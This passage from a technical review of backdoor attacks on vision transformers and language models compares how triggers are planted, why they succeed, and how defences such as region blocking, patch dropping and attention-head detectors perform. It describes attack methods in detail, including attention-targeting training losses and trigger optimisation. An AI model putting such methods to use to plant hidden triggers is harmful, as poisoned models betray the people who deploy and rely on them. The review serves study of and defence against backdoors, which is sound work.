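Moving the square off the grid lowered the success rate on DeiT-S by about two points, after a similar effect on DeiT-T. On the ResNets the rate rose slightly, so the new location was not harder in itself. The transformers probably did worse because a square that fills a patch gives them the same 768 input numbers on every photograph. When the square straddles four patches, three quarters of each patch still comes from the photograph, and no token is constant. A convolutional filter slides across the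 image and has no such boundaries. Exact alignment isn't necessary, though. A 24-pixel square in the corner, which fills one patch and spills into three others, did slightly better than the 16-pixel one on both DeiT models.

From these results, Yuan and colleagues conclude that transformers are more sensitive than CNNs to patch triggers and less sensitive to blended ones. The difference for patches is small, two to five points between models of roughly comparable size. They also conclude that transformers lose less accuracy. DeiT-S did lose less than ResNet-50, but DeiT-T and ResNet-18 lost almost exactly the same amount with the aligned square.

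The difference for blended triggers is much larger at 2% strength and mostly disappears at 4%. Learning the faintest trigger also greatly reduced the ResNets' clean accuracy, by more than ten points for ResNet-18. The DeiT models lost less than one point but hardly learned the trigger.

### Seven architectures compared

Subramanya and colleagues ranked more kinds of model, again with ordinary triggers. They poisoned 600 ImageNet pictures, froze each pretrained network and trained only its final linear layer for ten epochs. They averaged the results over ten pairs of source and target classes. They tested BadNets and two other attacks. Hidden Trigger uses correctly labelled pictures that look like the target class but produce internal features close to those of a stamped picture. WaNet warps the whole image slightly.

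| Architecture | BadNets | Hidden Trigger | WaNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT | 68.67% | 81.60% | 29.30% | 59.85% |
| ViT-Base | 69.60% | 61.40% | 41.80% | 57.60% |
| VGG16 | 63.00% | 55.00% | 12.80% | 43.60% |
| ResNet-18 | 56.20% | 41.80% | 26.00% | 41.33% |
| PatchConv | 46.20% | 38.40% | 35.40% | 40.00% |
| ResNet-50 | 52.40% | 34.80% | 32.22% | 39.80% |
| ResMLP | 27.00% | 23.20% | 27.80% | 26.00% |

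Subramanya and colleagues describe ViT as the least robust architecture, but CaiT, a deeper transformer that adds the class token only near the end, has a slightly higher average. ResMLP was the most resistant overall, but VGG16 and ResNet-18 resisted WaNet better.

ResMLP also divides the image into patches, but it mixes them using weights that are fixed after training and depend only on the patches' positions, so a trigger can't increase its own weight. Subramanya and colleagues suggest that this makes it difficult for a few tokens to dominate the result. An attention loss can't be written for such a model. Nor can one be written, without some adaptation, for state-space vision models such as Vision Mamba, which pass information along a sequence of patches instead of computing weights between every pair.

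ResMLP differs from ViT in more than attention, so Subramanya and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment. They replaced ViT-Small's self-attention layers with ResMLP's mixing layers, kept the class token and position vectors, and trained both the original and the altered model from scratch. The average attack success rate fell from 50.86% to 37.40%, with a drop for all three attacks. Clean accuracy also fell, from 78.19% to 72.65%, so it is unclear whether the altered model resisted triggers or simply learned poorer features. Less accurate models don't always resist attacks better, though. ResNet-18 was about seven points less accurate than ResNet-50, and the average attack success rate against it was slightly higher.

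PatchConv's result in the table complicates the claim that attention makes models more vulnerable. PatchConv is a convolutional network that ends with an attention layer instead of ordinary averaging, and it was about as resistant as the ResNets. Attention in one late layer apparently did not make a plain trigger much more effective.

Because the networks stayed frozen, the experiment measures how clearly a trigger shows up in their existing features. Yuan and colleagues trained the whole model, which lets it develop new features for the trigger. This may be one reason the gap between ResNets and transformers was much smaller in their results. They also used far more poisoned images.

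### Moving the trigger after training

Once a transformer has learned a trigger in one patch, the trigger often works in others. Liu and colleagues call this the trigger radiating effect, and found little sign of it in CNNs. They trained a small CNN on CIFAR-10 with a 3-pixel trigger and tested it at all 900 possible positions. The trigger worked where the network had learned it but failed when shifted by a few pixels. Its average success rate was about 10%, roughly what a ten-class model would score if it ignored the trigger. In a ViT trained on ImageNet, a faint pattern learned in the central patch had an average success rate of 79.76% over 196 positions.

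The two tests differ in more than architecture. The CNN had three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and its task had ten classes instead of 1,000. Fully connected layers have separate weights for each location, so such a network could easily learn that the trigger matters only in one corner. The CNN's trigger also moved one pixel at a time, while the transformer's moved by whole patches and stayed aligned with the patch grid.

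Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the test on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, with triggers that replaced pixels in the top left corner. The average success rates were 5.04% for a 3-pixel trigger and 7.52% for a 9-pixel one. They mapped the results for the first 10 and 30 steps in each direction. If the averages cover only those positions, the larger trigger worked in the equivalent of about 68 of 900 positions, or a square of roughly 8 by 8 pixels around its original place. This is better evidence for a difference between architectures, although the triggers were still much smaller than a ViT patch.

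The way a ViT encodes position offers an explanation. With $E$ for the linear map that all patches share and $r_j$ for the position vector of patch $j$, and leaving out normalisation, the trigger's key in the first layer is

$$k_j = W_K\,(E\,t + r_j)$$

where $W_K$ is the key map and $t$ the trigger's pixels. Moving the trigger from patch $j$ to patch $j'$ changes the key by $W_K(r_{j'} - r_j)$, which does not depend on the trigger. If the pattern is strong, this change is small in comparison with $E\,t$, and the model treats the trigger almost the same in both places.

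Two of Liu and colleagues' results fit this account. Making the central pattern eight times as strong raised the average success rate across positions from 67.01% to 98.89%. The faint corner trigger worked only along its own row and column, which matches Dosovitskiy and colleagues' finding that a ViT learns similar position vectors for patches in the same row or column.

The effect also depends on where the trigger is placed during training. A faint pattern learned in the centre did not work in the four corners. When Liu and colleagues alternated between two patches away from the corners, the average rose by about ten points, but with two opposite corners it was only 68.82%. Their attack, PASTA, uses nine positions in training and averaged 97.70% across all patches on ImageNet. On four other transformer designs, including BEiT and CaiT, it averaged at least 99.40%.

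Attracting attention is not enough to make a trigger work at every position. BadViT and DBIA both optimise the trigger to attract attention, but on ImageNet BadViT averaged 99.83% across positions and DBIA only 2.33%. Faintness does not explain DBIA's low result. On the ten-class subset of ImageNet, DBIA's trigger changed the pixels by a total distance of 227, which is about 76 per patch when spread evenly over its nine patches, while BadViT's single patch changed by 42. DBIA still averaged only 13.51% across positions on that subset, compared with 100% for BadViT.

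The attacks differ in other ways that might matter. BadViT raises attention in every layer, while DBIA optimises a single rollout map. DBIA's trigger also consists of nine different tokens, and the later layers may have learned to respond to those tokens combined with nine particular position vectors. Neither objective rewards success in new positions, so BadViT's result is a by-product of something that Liu and colleagues' experiments don't isolate.

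### Borrowing attention from another model

An attacker can also use an attention map from one model to attack another, even a CNN that has no attention. Gong and colleagues do this with their attention-guided placement method, which attacks a VGG, ResNet or ViT. They choose where to put the trigger using a map from a separate residual attention network, a CNN with added attention modules, which processes pictures of the target class. Each module computes features $T$ and a mask $S$, and passes on $(1+S)\,T$. The mask strengthens some locations, but its weights don't have to sum to one, so strengthening one location doesn't weaken the others.

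The attack also worked well on CNNs. With 0.1% of the CIFAR-100 training images poisoned (50 images), it succeeded 96.53% of the time, compared with 1.29% for BadNets. With 3% poisoned, the rates were 99.84% and 90.38%. These results can't be attributed to trigger placement alone, because the full method also optimises the trigger's pattern to activate a chosen neuron and keeps adjusting it as the model trains.

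BadViT's trigger had a similar advantage over a white square on DeiT-T at low poisoning rates. This advantage of optimised triggers is therefore not specific to transformers or to triggers that capture attention.

*MEGATRON* (Gong, Tian and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on transformers that uses attention to optimise the trigger pattern itself. It assumes that the attacker supplies some of the training pictures but can't see the victim's model or change any labels. The attacker trains a ViT-Base as a substitute and optimises the trigger on that. One term of the loss brings the last attention layer's output for a picture with the trigger closer to its output for a picture of the target class. Another raises the attention on an area around the trigger and lowers it elsewhere, much like DBIA's ideal map but with absolute instead of squared differences. The attention map in this term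 includes gradients of the target class's score, so unlike DBIA's, it depends on the label that the attacker wants.

The trigger carried over to three other transformers, with these success rates on pictures from a single source class:

| Dataset | DeiT | ViT-Small | CaiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.03% | 81.03% | 88.01% |
| GTSRB (German road signs) | 96.25% | 89.30% | 80.14% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.19% | 87.18% | 78.99% |
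| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 96.36% | 92.31% | 91.34% |

All three victims relate patches across the whole image and have a class token, so the table doesn't test transfer to models like Swin or ResNet. It also has no ViT-Base victim for comparison, so it doesn't show how much less successful the attack is when the attacker works with a substitute model.

On DeiT, most of Megatron's improvement over random triggers came from the term that imitates the target class. Random triggers succeeded between 42% and 52% of the time on the four datasets. Adding this term raised the success rate to between 89% and 93%, and the term for attention around the trigger added another three to seven percentage points.

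## Does the trigger win because it captures attention?

Capturing attention might only accompany a backdoor's success, might help cause it, or might be necessary for it. The attention ratios that Lv and colleagues reported for DBIA bear mainly on the first and weakest of these claims, because they record attention without changing it. Researchers have to alter attention and see whether the attack success rate changes to show that capturing it helps. A single trigger that works without capturing attention would be enough to show that it isn't necessary.

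A trigger can reach the class token of a ViT or DeiT only if it receives some attention, so "capture" has to mean taking an unusually large share of attention.

### The debate over attention as explanation

Language researchers had already argued over whether attention weights explain a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained recurrent networks, which process a text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. They ranked the words of each text by attention and compared that ranking with two others, one based on gradients and one on how much the output changed when they deleted a word. On film reviews, the average correlation was about 0.37 for gradients and 0.30 for deletion, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. When the task was to tell hockey posts from baseball posts, the correlation with gradients was only about 0.1.

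In a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients was about 0.65 on both tasks. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network had already mixed the words before the attention layer weighted them. Deep layers of a vision transformer have the same problem, because earlier layers have already mixed the patches.

They also changed the attention weights of trained networks without changing anything else. In one negative film review, the network attended mostly to the word "waste". Weights that favoured the word "was" gave practically the same output, and shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006. For many other texts, they found very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged.

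The finding that attention can usually be rearranged without much effect may not apply to triggers. One of the tasks was to identify diabetes patients from hospital discharge summaries, where a few words strongly indicate the diagnosis. For patients with diabetes, moving attention off those words often changed the prediction a lot. A trigger is also a small feature that determines the label, so moving attention off it may have a similar effect.

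Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had set the attention weights by hand, separately for each text. A trained network computes its weights and might never produce those alternatives. They therefore trained whole networks to give the same predictions with different attention. This worked too, but the attention could not change as much without affecting the predictions.

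They then gave the weights to a simple model that looked at each word on its own. With the original network's weights, this model had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.905 on film reviews. It scored 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a network trained to attend differently. The original weights evidently held information about which words mattered, even though another network could reach the same predictions without them.

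Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a model's output depends on whether the explanation has to be faithful to the model's workings or only plausible to a reader. Showing that a backdoor trigger works because it captures attention requires a faithful explanation. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out that both sides of this debate rely mainly on experiments. Those experiments used networks with one attention layer, while ViT-Base has 144 attention heads across 12 layers.

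### What a rollout map adds

Most attention maps of backdoored vision transformers come from rollout, which has weaknesses. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of models that classify breast scans, calls rollout "empirically motivated and not theoretically justified". *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) compared explanation methods on text tasks and questions about images. On one measure of faithfulness, rollout scored 0.105, compared with 0.000 for random importance scores and 0.360 for raw attention.

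Rollout does better on some vision transformers. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* tested it on a small ViT by deleting the patches it ranked highest and tracking how fast the model's confidence fell. Rollout scored 0.221 (lower is better), compared with 0.480 for a random ranking. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (2024) found, on three ImageNet models, that combining attention across layers, as rollout does, made maps more faithful, and that adding gradients, which rollout doesn't use, helped even more.

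A bright trigger on an attention rollout map is reasonable evidence that the patch matters to the model, but it doesn't show why. The attention may have made the backdoor work, or the model may have learned during training that the trigger predicts the target class and attended to it as a by-product.

### Training a text model to attend to the trigger

In text models, extra attention to the trigger can be a by-product of an ordinary backdoor. Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Attention-Enhancing Backdoor Attacks Against BERT-based Models*, planted such a backdoor in BERT, a transformer for text, without a training loss that targeted attention. Trigger words then received 12.5% of the attention on average, compared with 4.2% in a model without the backdoor. In the 1% of heads where attention was most concentrated, they received 89.0%, compared with 21.0% without the backdoor. Attention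 on texts without the trigger stayed normal.

Lyu and colleagues then reversed the order and trained the attention directly, with what they call the Trojan Attention Loss:

$$L_{\text{TAL}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x'} \frac{1}{nH} \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A^{h}_{i \to T}(x')$$

Here $N$ is the number of training texts with the trigger, $n$ is the number of tokens in a text, and $H$ is the number of heads, which are chosen at random in each layer. The attention from token $i$ to the trigger in head $h$ is $A^{h}_{i \to T}$. Training minimises this loss together with the usual errors on clean and triggered texts, which pushes the chosen heads to attend to the trigger.

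Lyu and colleagues kept the trigger fixed and optimised the model instead, so they could compare each attack with and without the attention loss. The table gives success rates for BERT on a two-class sentiment task with 1% of the training texts poisoned.

| Trigger | Correct labels, without loss | Correct labels, with loss | Changed labels, without loss | Changed labels, with loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
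| Rare word (BadNets) | 21.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Fixed sentence | 57.6% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Writing style | 38.4% | 49.1% | 60.9% | 74.2% |
| Sentence structure | 36.1% | 43.9% | 60.8% | 67.8% |

The loss helped the rare-word trigger much more when the labels stayed correct. Without the loss, the trigger caused few errors beyond the model's usual rate of about 10% on ordinary texts. With it, the attack always worked, and clean accuracy rose slightly, from 90.1% to 91.2%. When the attacker could change the labels, the attack already worked without the loss, so adding it could barely improve the results.

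The gains were much smaller when the trigger was a writing style or sentence structure, perhaps because these triggers have no particular word for the heads to attend to. The gains also varied by model. On RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, an attack that alters the model's output representations improved from 15.6% to only 41.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.8% to 80.4%.

Lyu and colleagues also varied the share of the chosen heads' attention that the loss directed to the trigger. The success rate rose with that share, and the attack worked well once the share passed about 60%. This makes it more likely that attention itself helped, rather than just the presence of an extra loss.

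These results are good evidence that attention helps a text model *learn* a backdoor from few examples. The heads pass more of the trigger's signal to later layers, which gives the model more to learn from. But the loss also changes other parameters, and the comparison doesn't show how much the trained model still depends on its attention to the trigger. Zheng and colleagues' ablation of TrojViT, in which an attention term improved an image trigger, has a similar limitation, because changing a trigger's pixels to attract attention also changes the content that the trigger passes on.

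### Disabling attention heads

A more direct test is to change attention in a trained model. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) did this in a backdoored language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by making one attention head at a time weight all tokens equally. The head still passes information along, but it no longer selects which tokens the information comes from. In the layers most important to the backdoor, doing this to a single head cut the attack success rate by 38.2% to 60.2%, depending on the trigger.

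This is stronger evidence for a causal role than any attention map. But equal weights remove everything the head normally selects, including words unrelated to the trigger. In *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, Lyu (2025) instead pruned heads whose attention moved to the trigger, and accuracy on texts with the trigger improved. Pruning removes both the head's selection and the content it passes on, so the improvement can't show which of them mattered.

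Good controls help rule out general damage. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied triggers that switch a model's language. It compared disabling important heads with disabling the same number of random heads, and it used fake triggers of the same length as the real ones. It also used activation patching, which replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another.

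The same idea could isolate the effect of attention capture in vision transformers. Researchers could run a model on an image with the trigger but use the attention weights recorded from the same image without it. The trigger's content would still be present, but it could not attract extra attention. If the backdoor still worked, it would not need attention capture in that model. If it failed, attention would be part of the cause.

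### Successful backdoors with little change in attention

Some image backdoors work without shifting attention much. Wang and colleagues compared DeiT-B's attention maps for the same ImageNet images with and without the trigger. They added up the absolute change over all patches and averaged the result over images to get a score. If each map sums to one, total gains equal total losses, so half the score is the share of attention that moved.

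| Attack | Change in attention | Implied share moved | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBIA | 0.503 | 25% | 97.38% |
| BadViT | 0.417 | 21% | 99.76% |
| TrojViT | 0.399 | 20% | 98.98% |
| BadNets | 0.091 | 4.6% | 96.03% |
| AIBA | 0.078 | 3.9% | 99.97% |
| WaNet | 0.011 | 0.6% | 93.84% |

The three attacks that optimise for attention changed it four to six times as much as BadNets, and yet all of them had success rates within four percentage points of it. AIBA had the highest rate and nearly the smallest change. Wang and colleagues repeated the AIBA test on four models and two datasets, and the success rate was never below 99.94%, while the change in attention never exceeded 0.078. (The success rates for DBIA and TrojViT are probably the borrowed figures mentioned earlier.)

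So a trigger doesn't have to cause a large shift in attention. It's less clear whether it has to *receive* a lot, because the measure only records changes. AIBA's trigger lies in patches that already had much of the attention, so the model may attend to it heavily despite its low score. The BadNets trigger could also have captured a modest amount of attention. If it filled one patch and gained all of the 4.6%, it would have gained about nine times the share each patch would get if attention were spread evenly. WaNet, the warping attack, is the clearest counterexample to the idea that triggers win by capturing attention, since it moved almost none.

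Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with ViT-Base. On ImageNet, the average change in attention was 0.0073 for DBIA, 0.0018 for BadNets and 0.0001 for their own attack, PASTA. All three attacks succeeded more than 99.5% of the time. These attention figures are on a different scale from those of Wang and colleagues. PASTA changed the attention maps so little that Liu and colleagues wrote that it "remains unclear how the trigger pattern is captured within ViTs".

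An attention map averaged over heads may change only slightly even when a few heads change a lot, as the backdoored BERT model showed. If one of the 12 heads in a ViT-Base layer moved all its attention to the trigger, the layer's average would rise by at most about eight percentage points. The results of Wang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues are therefore strong evidence that a trigger can work without visibly shifting the averaged map, but weaker evidence that it can work without a few specialised heads.

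### How a trigger can work with little attention

A large value can make up for a small attention weight, and a simple model shows how large it must be. Suppose later layers recognise the target class by one direction in the class token's vector. Let $b$ be the trigger's value along that direction and $p$ its attention weight. Suppose also that 195 background patches share the remaining attention equally, and that their values along that direction vary independently around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$. Their weighted sum then has a standard deviation of about $(1-p)\sigma/14$. For the trigger's contribution, $pb$, to be three times that, $b$ must be about $42\sigma$ if the trigger gets the same attention as each background patch. It must be about $4\sigma$ if the trigger gets 5% of the attention, and about $0.01\sigma$ if it gets 95%.

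A trigger spread over the whole image can also change the output without moving attention. If it shifts every patch's value by the same small amount $\delta$, the output shifts by exactly $\delta$ for any pattern of attention over the patches, because the weights add up to one. With equal weights, a shift of $0.21\sigma$ would be enough to stand out.

### Finding the trigger's direction

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* looked for such a direction in real models. The study used ViT-Base models that other researchers had already backdoored with seven kinds of ordinary trigger, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. For each training image in a sample, the experimenters recorded the model's activations with and without the trigger and averaged the differences:

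$$r^{l} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(z^{l}(x'_n) - z^{l}(x_n)\big)$$

Here $z^l$ is the model's internal state after layer $l$. Averaging cancels most of what varies between images and leaves what the trigger consistently adds. One version uses the class token alone, and another uses all the tokens together. Both require copies of the trigger, so the method is useful for studying backdoors but isn't a practical defence.

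To test whether the direction matters, they added it to the activations of clean images and subtracted it from those of triggered images. They also removed it from the model's weights. With $\hat{r}$ as the direction scaled to length one, each matrix $W$ that adds to the tokens became

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top} W$$

The experimenters changed the patch embedding and the output matrices of every attention and feed-forward layer so that these matrices could no longer add anything along the trigger's direction, $\hat{r}$. For example, if $\hat{r} = (1, 0)$ and a layer would have added $(3, 2)$ to a token, it now adds $(0, 2)$.

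The table covers the 33 models whose backdoors worked at least 90% of the time. The columns for adding and subtracting use the direction from all tokens.

| Dataset | Models | Success before | Clean images sent to target class by adding | Triggered images corrected by subtracting | Success after removal | Clean accuracy, before and after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6% | 96.5% | 70.6% | 0.3% | 95.4%, 93.9% |
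| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9% | 87.5% | 39.5% | 15.9% | 78.6%, 78.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 99.0% | 99.5% | 51.9% | 1.3% | 70.7%, 70.4% |
| All | 33 | 97.7% | 93.7% | 53.8% | 6.7% | 82.8%, 82.0% |

Adding the direction activated the backdoor in almost all clean images. This is a weak test in an early layer, because the average difference there is close to the trigger's own embedding, and adding it is much like pasting an average trigger into the image. The class-token version avoids that problem but was less effective. Adding it sent 67.6% of clean images to the target class, and subtracting it corrected 21.3% of triggered ones. The experimenters didn't tune the strength of these changes, so better results may be possible.

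The strongest evidence comes from removing the direction from the weights, which nearly eliminated the backdoor and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point on average. The models then labelled 64.7% of triggered images correctly, compared with 2.1% before. The remaining gap to clean accuracy may be partly because the trigger covers or distorts the picture.

Removing the direction cut the attack's success rate to below 5% in every case except one. On CIFAR-100 at a 5% poisoning rate, the Blended attack, which mixes a fixed cartoon into the whole image, still worked 53.9% of the time, down from 99.5%, so a single direction didn't account for the whole backdoor.

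An experiment with adversarial images supports the same conclusion. The experimenters searched for small pixel changes that would alter the predicted labels of triggered images, without using the trigger's direction in the search. Roughly 20% to 50% of the images returned to their original class. In the later layers, the changes to the class token pointed strongly against the trigger's direction, often even when the image ended up in another wrong class. The pixel changes apparently undid the backdoor's prediction by acting on the same internal signal.

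When the search started from clean images, it sometimes reproduced the signal of a faint trigger but not that of a visible patch. In the seventh layer of a CIFAR-100 model, the changes that led to the target class had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 with the direction for BPP, an attack that coarsens the image's colours. The average was 0.08 for BadNets, which uses a visible patch.

### Local and spread-out triggers in different layers

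The experimenters repeated the additions and subtractions in each layer to locate the trigger's signal. For fixed patterns such as the BadNets patch, the all-token direction worked best in the earliest layers. The class-token direction had almost no effect there, then became effective over two or three layers. Until then, the signal was in the patch tokens.

Three fainter attacks, WaNet, BPP and SSBA, reached the class token earlier. For SSBA, which hides a different faint pattern in each image, the rise began around the fifth or sixth layer on all three datasets. The all-token direction was less effective in the earliest layers for WaNet and BPP because their triggers differ from image to image, so an average describes them poorly.

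A faint, widespread disturbance probably arrives earlier because the model can detect it in each patch separately. To detect a fixed pattern, the model has to find particular features in particular places and then combine them. This also explains why the Blended cartoon behaves like a local patch in the early layers even though it covers the whole picture. Its content differs from patch to patch, so no single feature represents it everywhere.

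Tests on DeiT-S and Swin-S gave similar results, with the average over all tokens replacing the class token in Swin-S. The class-token direction worked only in the last few layers for BadNets, but began to work around the middle layers for WaNet. If a local patch's signal usually reaches the class token this late, that may help explain why TrojViT did poorly when Zheng and colleagues optimised attention only in the early layers.

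### The route and the signal

Attention carries a local trigger's signal to the class token, but the signal itself seems to produce the target class. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, removing one direction disabled most of the backdoors while leaving every attention layer in place. This doesn't prove that attention on the trigger was unchanged. The model computes queries and keys from the same tokens, so removing the direction may also have reduced other tokens' attention to the trigger. The experiments didn't alter attention weights directly, and none of the models had an attention-maximising trigger.

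Planting DBIA's backdoor leaves the model's attention on the trigger unchanged, yet it raised the attack's success rate on DeiT from 0.08% to 97.38%. Capturing attention was therefore not enough by itself to produce the target class.

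## Can defenders use the captured attention to find the trigger?

An attention-maximising trigger shows up as a bright spot on the model's attention map. A defender who has the model can compute that map for every incoming image, then cover the spot or reject images whose attention looks abnormal. Triggers that draw more attention should be easier to find.

### Covering the brightest region

Subramanya and colleagues tested the most direct version of this defence. They drew a heat map for each image (gradient-based rollout for transformers, Grad-CAM for CNNs), smoothed it, blocked out the brightest region and ran the model again. The defender needs only a rough idea of how large the trigger might be.

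They used the Hidden Trigger attack, whose 30-pixel trigger never appears in the training images.

| Model | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 61.40% | 16.40% | 79.04% | 76.94% |
| CaiT | 81.60% | 31.00% | 81.72% | 74.20% |
| PatchConv | 38.40% | 14.40% | 80.26% | 76.00% |
| VGG16 | 55.00% | 49.00% | 71.59% | 58.95% |
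| ResNet-18 | 41.80% | 42.60% | 66.67% | 55.37% |
| ResNet-50 | 34.80% | 37.20% | 73.94% | 63.53% |

On ViT-Base, blocking prevented almost three quarters of the successful attacks and lowered accuracy by 2.1 points. Some loss of accuracy is inevitable because the defence covers part of every image, even those without a trigger. On VGG16 and the ResNets, blocking barely affected the attack and lowered accuracy by more than ten points. Blocking also worked on PatchConv, which uses attention only at the end, so a single attention layer may be enough to locate a trigger.

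Subramanya and colleagues tried blocks from 10 to 70 pixels across. Every size lowered the attack success rate, and a block the same size as the trigger worked best. Dropping the tokens with the highest heat-map values during training helped further. With that training, the attack success rate on ViT-Base was 42.00% without blocking at test time and 8.00% with it.

Blocking was much less effective against WaNet, whose warping leaves no single region to cover. It lowered the attack's success rate on ViT-Base from 41.80% to 36.00%, while blocking a random region lowered it to 39.60%.

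The experiments didn't include attention-maximising triggers. These triggers should produce brighter spots, but the block also has to cover enough of the trigger. A 30-pixel block can hide all of BadViT's 16-pixel trigger but at most 39% of DBIA's 48-pixel square. TrojViT can split its trigger across several separate patches, and one small block might cover only some of them.

### Dropping and shuffling patches

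A defender can also look for a trigger without computing an attention map. The method in *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* removes random patches from an image many times and counts how often the predicted label changes. An ordinary photograph usually keeps its label because much of the object remains visible. An image with a small patch trigger tends to lose the target label when the removed patches include the trigger.

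Dropping patches works poorly against a trigger that covers the whole image, since most of the trigger always remains. For these triggers, the method shuffles the patches instead. Shuffling breaks up objects, so clean images often change label, but a widespread trigger still works in most arrangements. In both cases the count is

$$F(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big\{ f(R_t(x)) \neq f(x) \big\}$$

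where $R_t$ is the random dropping or shuffling in trial $t$, $T$ is the number of trials, and the bracket counts 1 when the label changes and 0 otherwise. The defender first applies both operations to a small set of clean images. The method then flags a new image if dropping changes its label more often than it does for 90% of the clean images, or if shuffling changes it less often than for 90% of them.

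The table gives results for two attacks, BadNets and ReFool, which blends a faint reflection into the image. Each cell shows the share of triggered images the method detected, then the share of clean images it flagged (the false alarm rate).

| Attack and dataset | ViT | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 90.08%, 0.52% | 88.80%, 10.67% |
| BadNets, GTSRB | 94.89%, 1.22% | 93.80%, 10.01% |
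| BadNets, Tiny ImageNet | 95.80%, 35.25% | 99.00%, 43.52% |
| ReFool, CIFAR-10 | 90.00%, 16.80% | 48.90%, 10.70% |
| ReFool, GTSRB | 84.10%, 4.40% | 80.20%, 3.40% |
| ReFool, Tiny ImageNet | 90.90%, 12.30% | 12.00%, 4.00% |

The method generally worked better on ViT than on ResNet-18, raising fewer false alarms against BadNets and detecting more of the triggered images against ReFool. Under BadNets, ViT's false-alarm rate was below 3% on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB but far higher on Tiny ImageNet, although the paper's text reports less than 3% for transformers.

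The same counts can help clean a poisoned training set. The researchers trained a ViT on the poisoned data for 50 epochs, used it to find and remove suspicious images, and retrained on the rest. BadNets then succeeded 10.01% of the time on CIFAR-10, 0.48% on GTSRB and 0.51% on Tiny ImageNet. A model without a backdoor would have about the same rates if the test included images already in the target class. Clean accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point.

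### Did patch dropping fail against BadViT?

Yuan and colleagues tested patch dropping against their own attack on ImageNet, with 500 triggered and 500 clean images, and concluded that it could not tell them apart. Their table is ambiguous, however. It has one column headed TPR, the share of triggered images detected, and another headed TNR. These are four of its twelve settings:

| Patches dropped | Trials | TPR | TNR |
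|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 70.86% | 70.74% |
| 1% | 100 | 99.60% | 99.60% |
| 5% | 100 | 35.93% | 38.08% |
| 10% | 100 | 14.97% | 17.43% |

TNR normally means the true negative rate, the share of clean images that a detector correctly does not flag. By that definition, patch dropping was almost perfect in the second row. Yuan and colleagues instead treat the column as the share of clean images wrongly flagged, which would make the detector useless. The confusion may come from the patch-processing paper, which defines TNR in the usual way in its text but calls it the "clean-sample mis-detection rate" in a figure caption.

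Yuan and colleagues' reading fits the numbers better. The two columns are within five points of each other in all twelve settings, as they would be if the detector flagged clean and triggered images equally often. On the usual reading, the detector would be almost perfect in the second row and much worse than guessing in the last, where it would catch 15% of triggered images and flag 83% of clean ones.

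Near-perfect detection in the second row would also be hard to explain. If each patch has a 1% chance of removal in each trial, a one-patch trigger survives all 100 trials in about 37% of images ($0.99^{100}$). The label should rarely change in those images, so the method could hardly detect 99.60% of triggered images. But Yuan and colleagues' reading has a problem too, because limits taken from clean images should not flag 99.60% of other clean images. They don't say which percentile they used to set the limits.

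The retest in *DetectViT* had a clearer outcome. The backdoor was BadViT, planted in a DeiT-T fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 object categories. Patch processing detected 90.61% of the triggered images and wrongly flagged 18.42% of the clean ones. It would rate a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one about 89% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

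The thresholds used in patch processing may account for most of its false alarms. Each of its two rules flags up to about 10% of clean images by design, so together they can flag about 20%. Across eight attacks in the same paper, its false alarm rates were between 17% and 27%, about what these thresholds would produce if the experimenters kept the default percentiles.

The difference in datasets could explain why the method did worse on ImageNet. In 100 trials that each drop 10% of the patches, a one-patch trigger disappears about ten times, so the label should change about ten times. A clean photograph whose top two labels have nearly equal scores may change label even more often. Such photographs are probably more common in ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, than in Caltech-101, which has 101. The high false alarm rate on Tiny ImageNet fits this explanation, but no one has run the two BadViT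 tests under matching conditions.

### Comparing the attention heads

*DetectViT* also introduced a detector that uses the attention weights. One score measures how a prominent trigger makes a layer's normally diverse heads more alike, and another measures the uneven effect of a faint, image-wide trigger.

For head $h$ in layer $l$, let $a^{l,h}$ be the class token's weights on the patches, rescaled so that they add up to one. The consistency score measures how similar the heads' maps are. It takes the cosine similarity of every pair of heads in a layer, averages over the pairs, and keeps the highest average from any layer:

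$$S_{\text{cons}} = \max_{l}\; \frac{2}{H(H-1)} \sum_{h<h'} \frac{a^{l,h}\cdot a^{l,h'}}{\lVert a^{l,h}\rVert\,\lVert a^{l,h'}\rVert}$$

where $H$ is the number of heads. The entropy-variance score starts from the entropy of each head's map, which is low when the head concentrates on a few patches and high when it spreads its attention evenly. It measures how much this varies between heads, again keeping the highest value from any layer:

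$$E^{l,h} = -\sum_i a^{l,h}_i \log a^{l,h}_i, \qquad S_{\text{var}} = \max_{l}\; \text{Var}_h\big(E^{l,h}\big)$$

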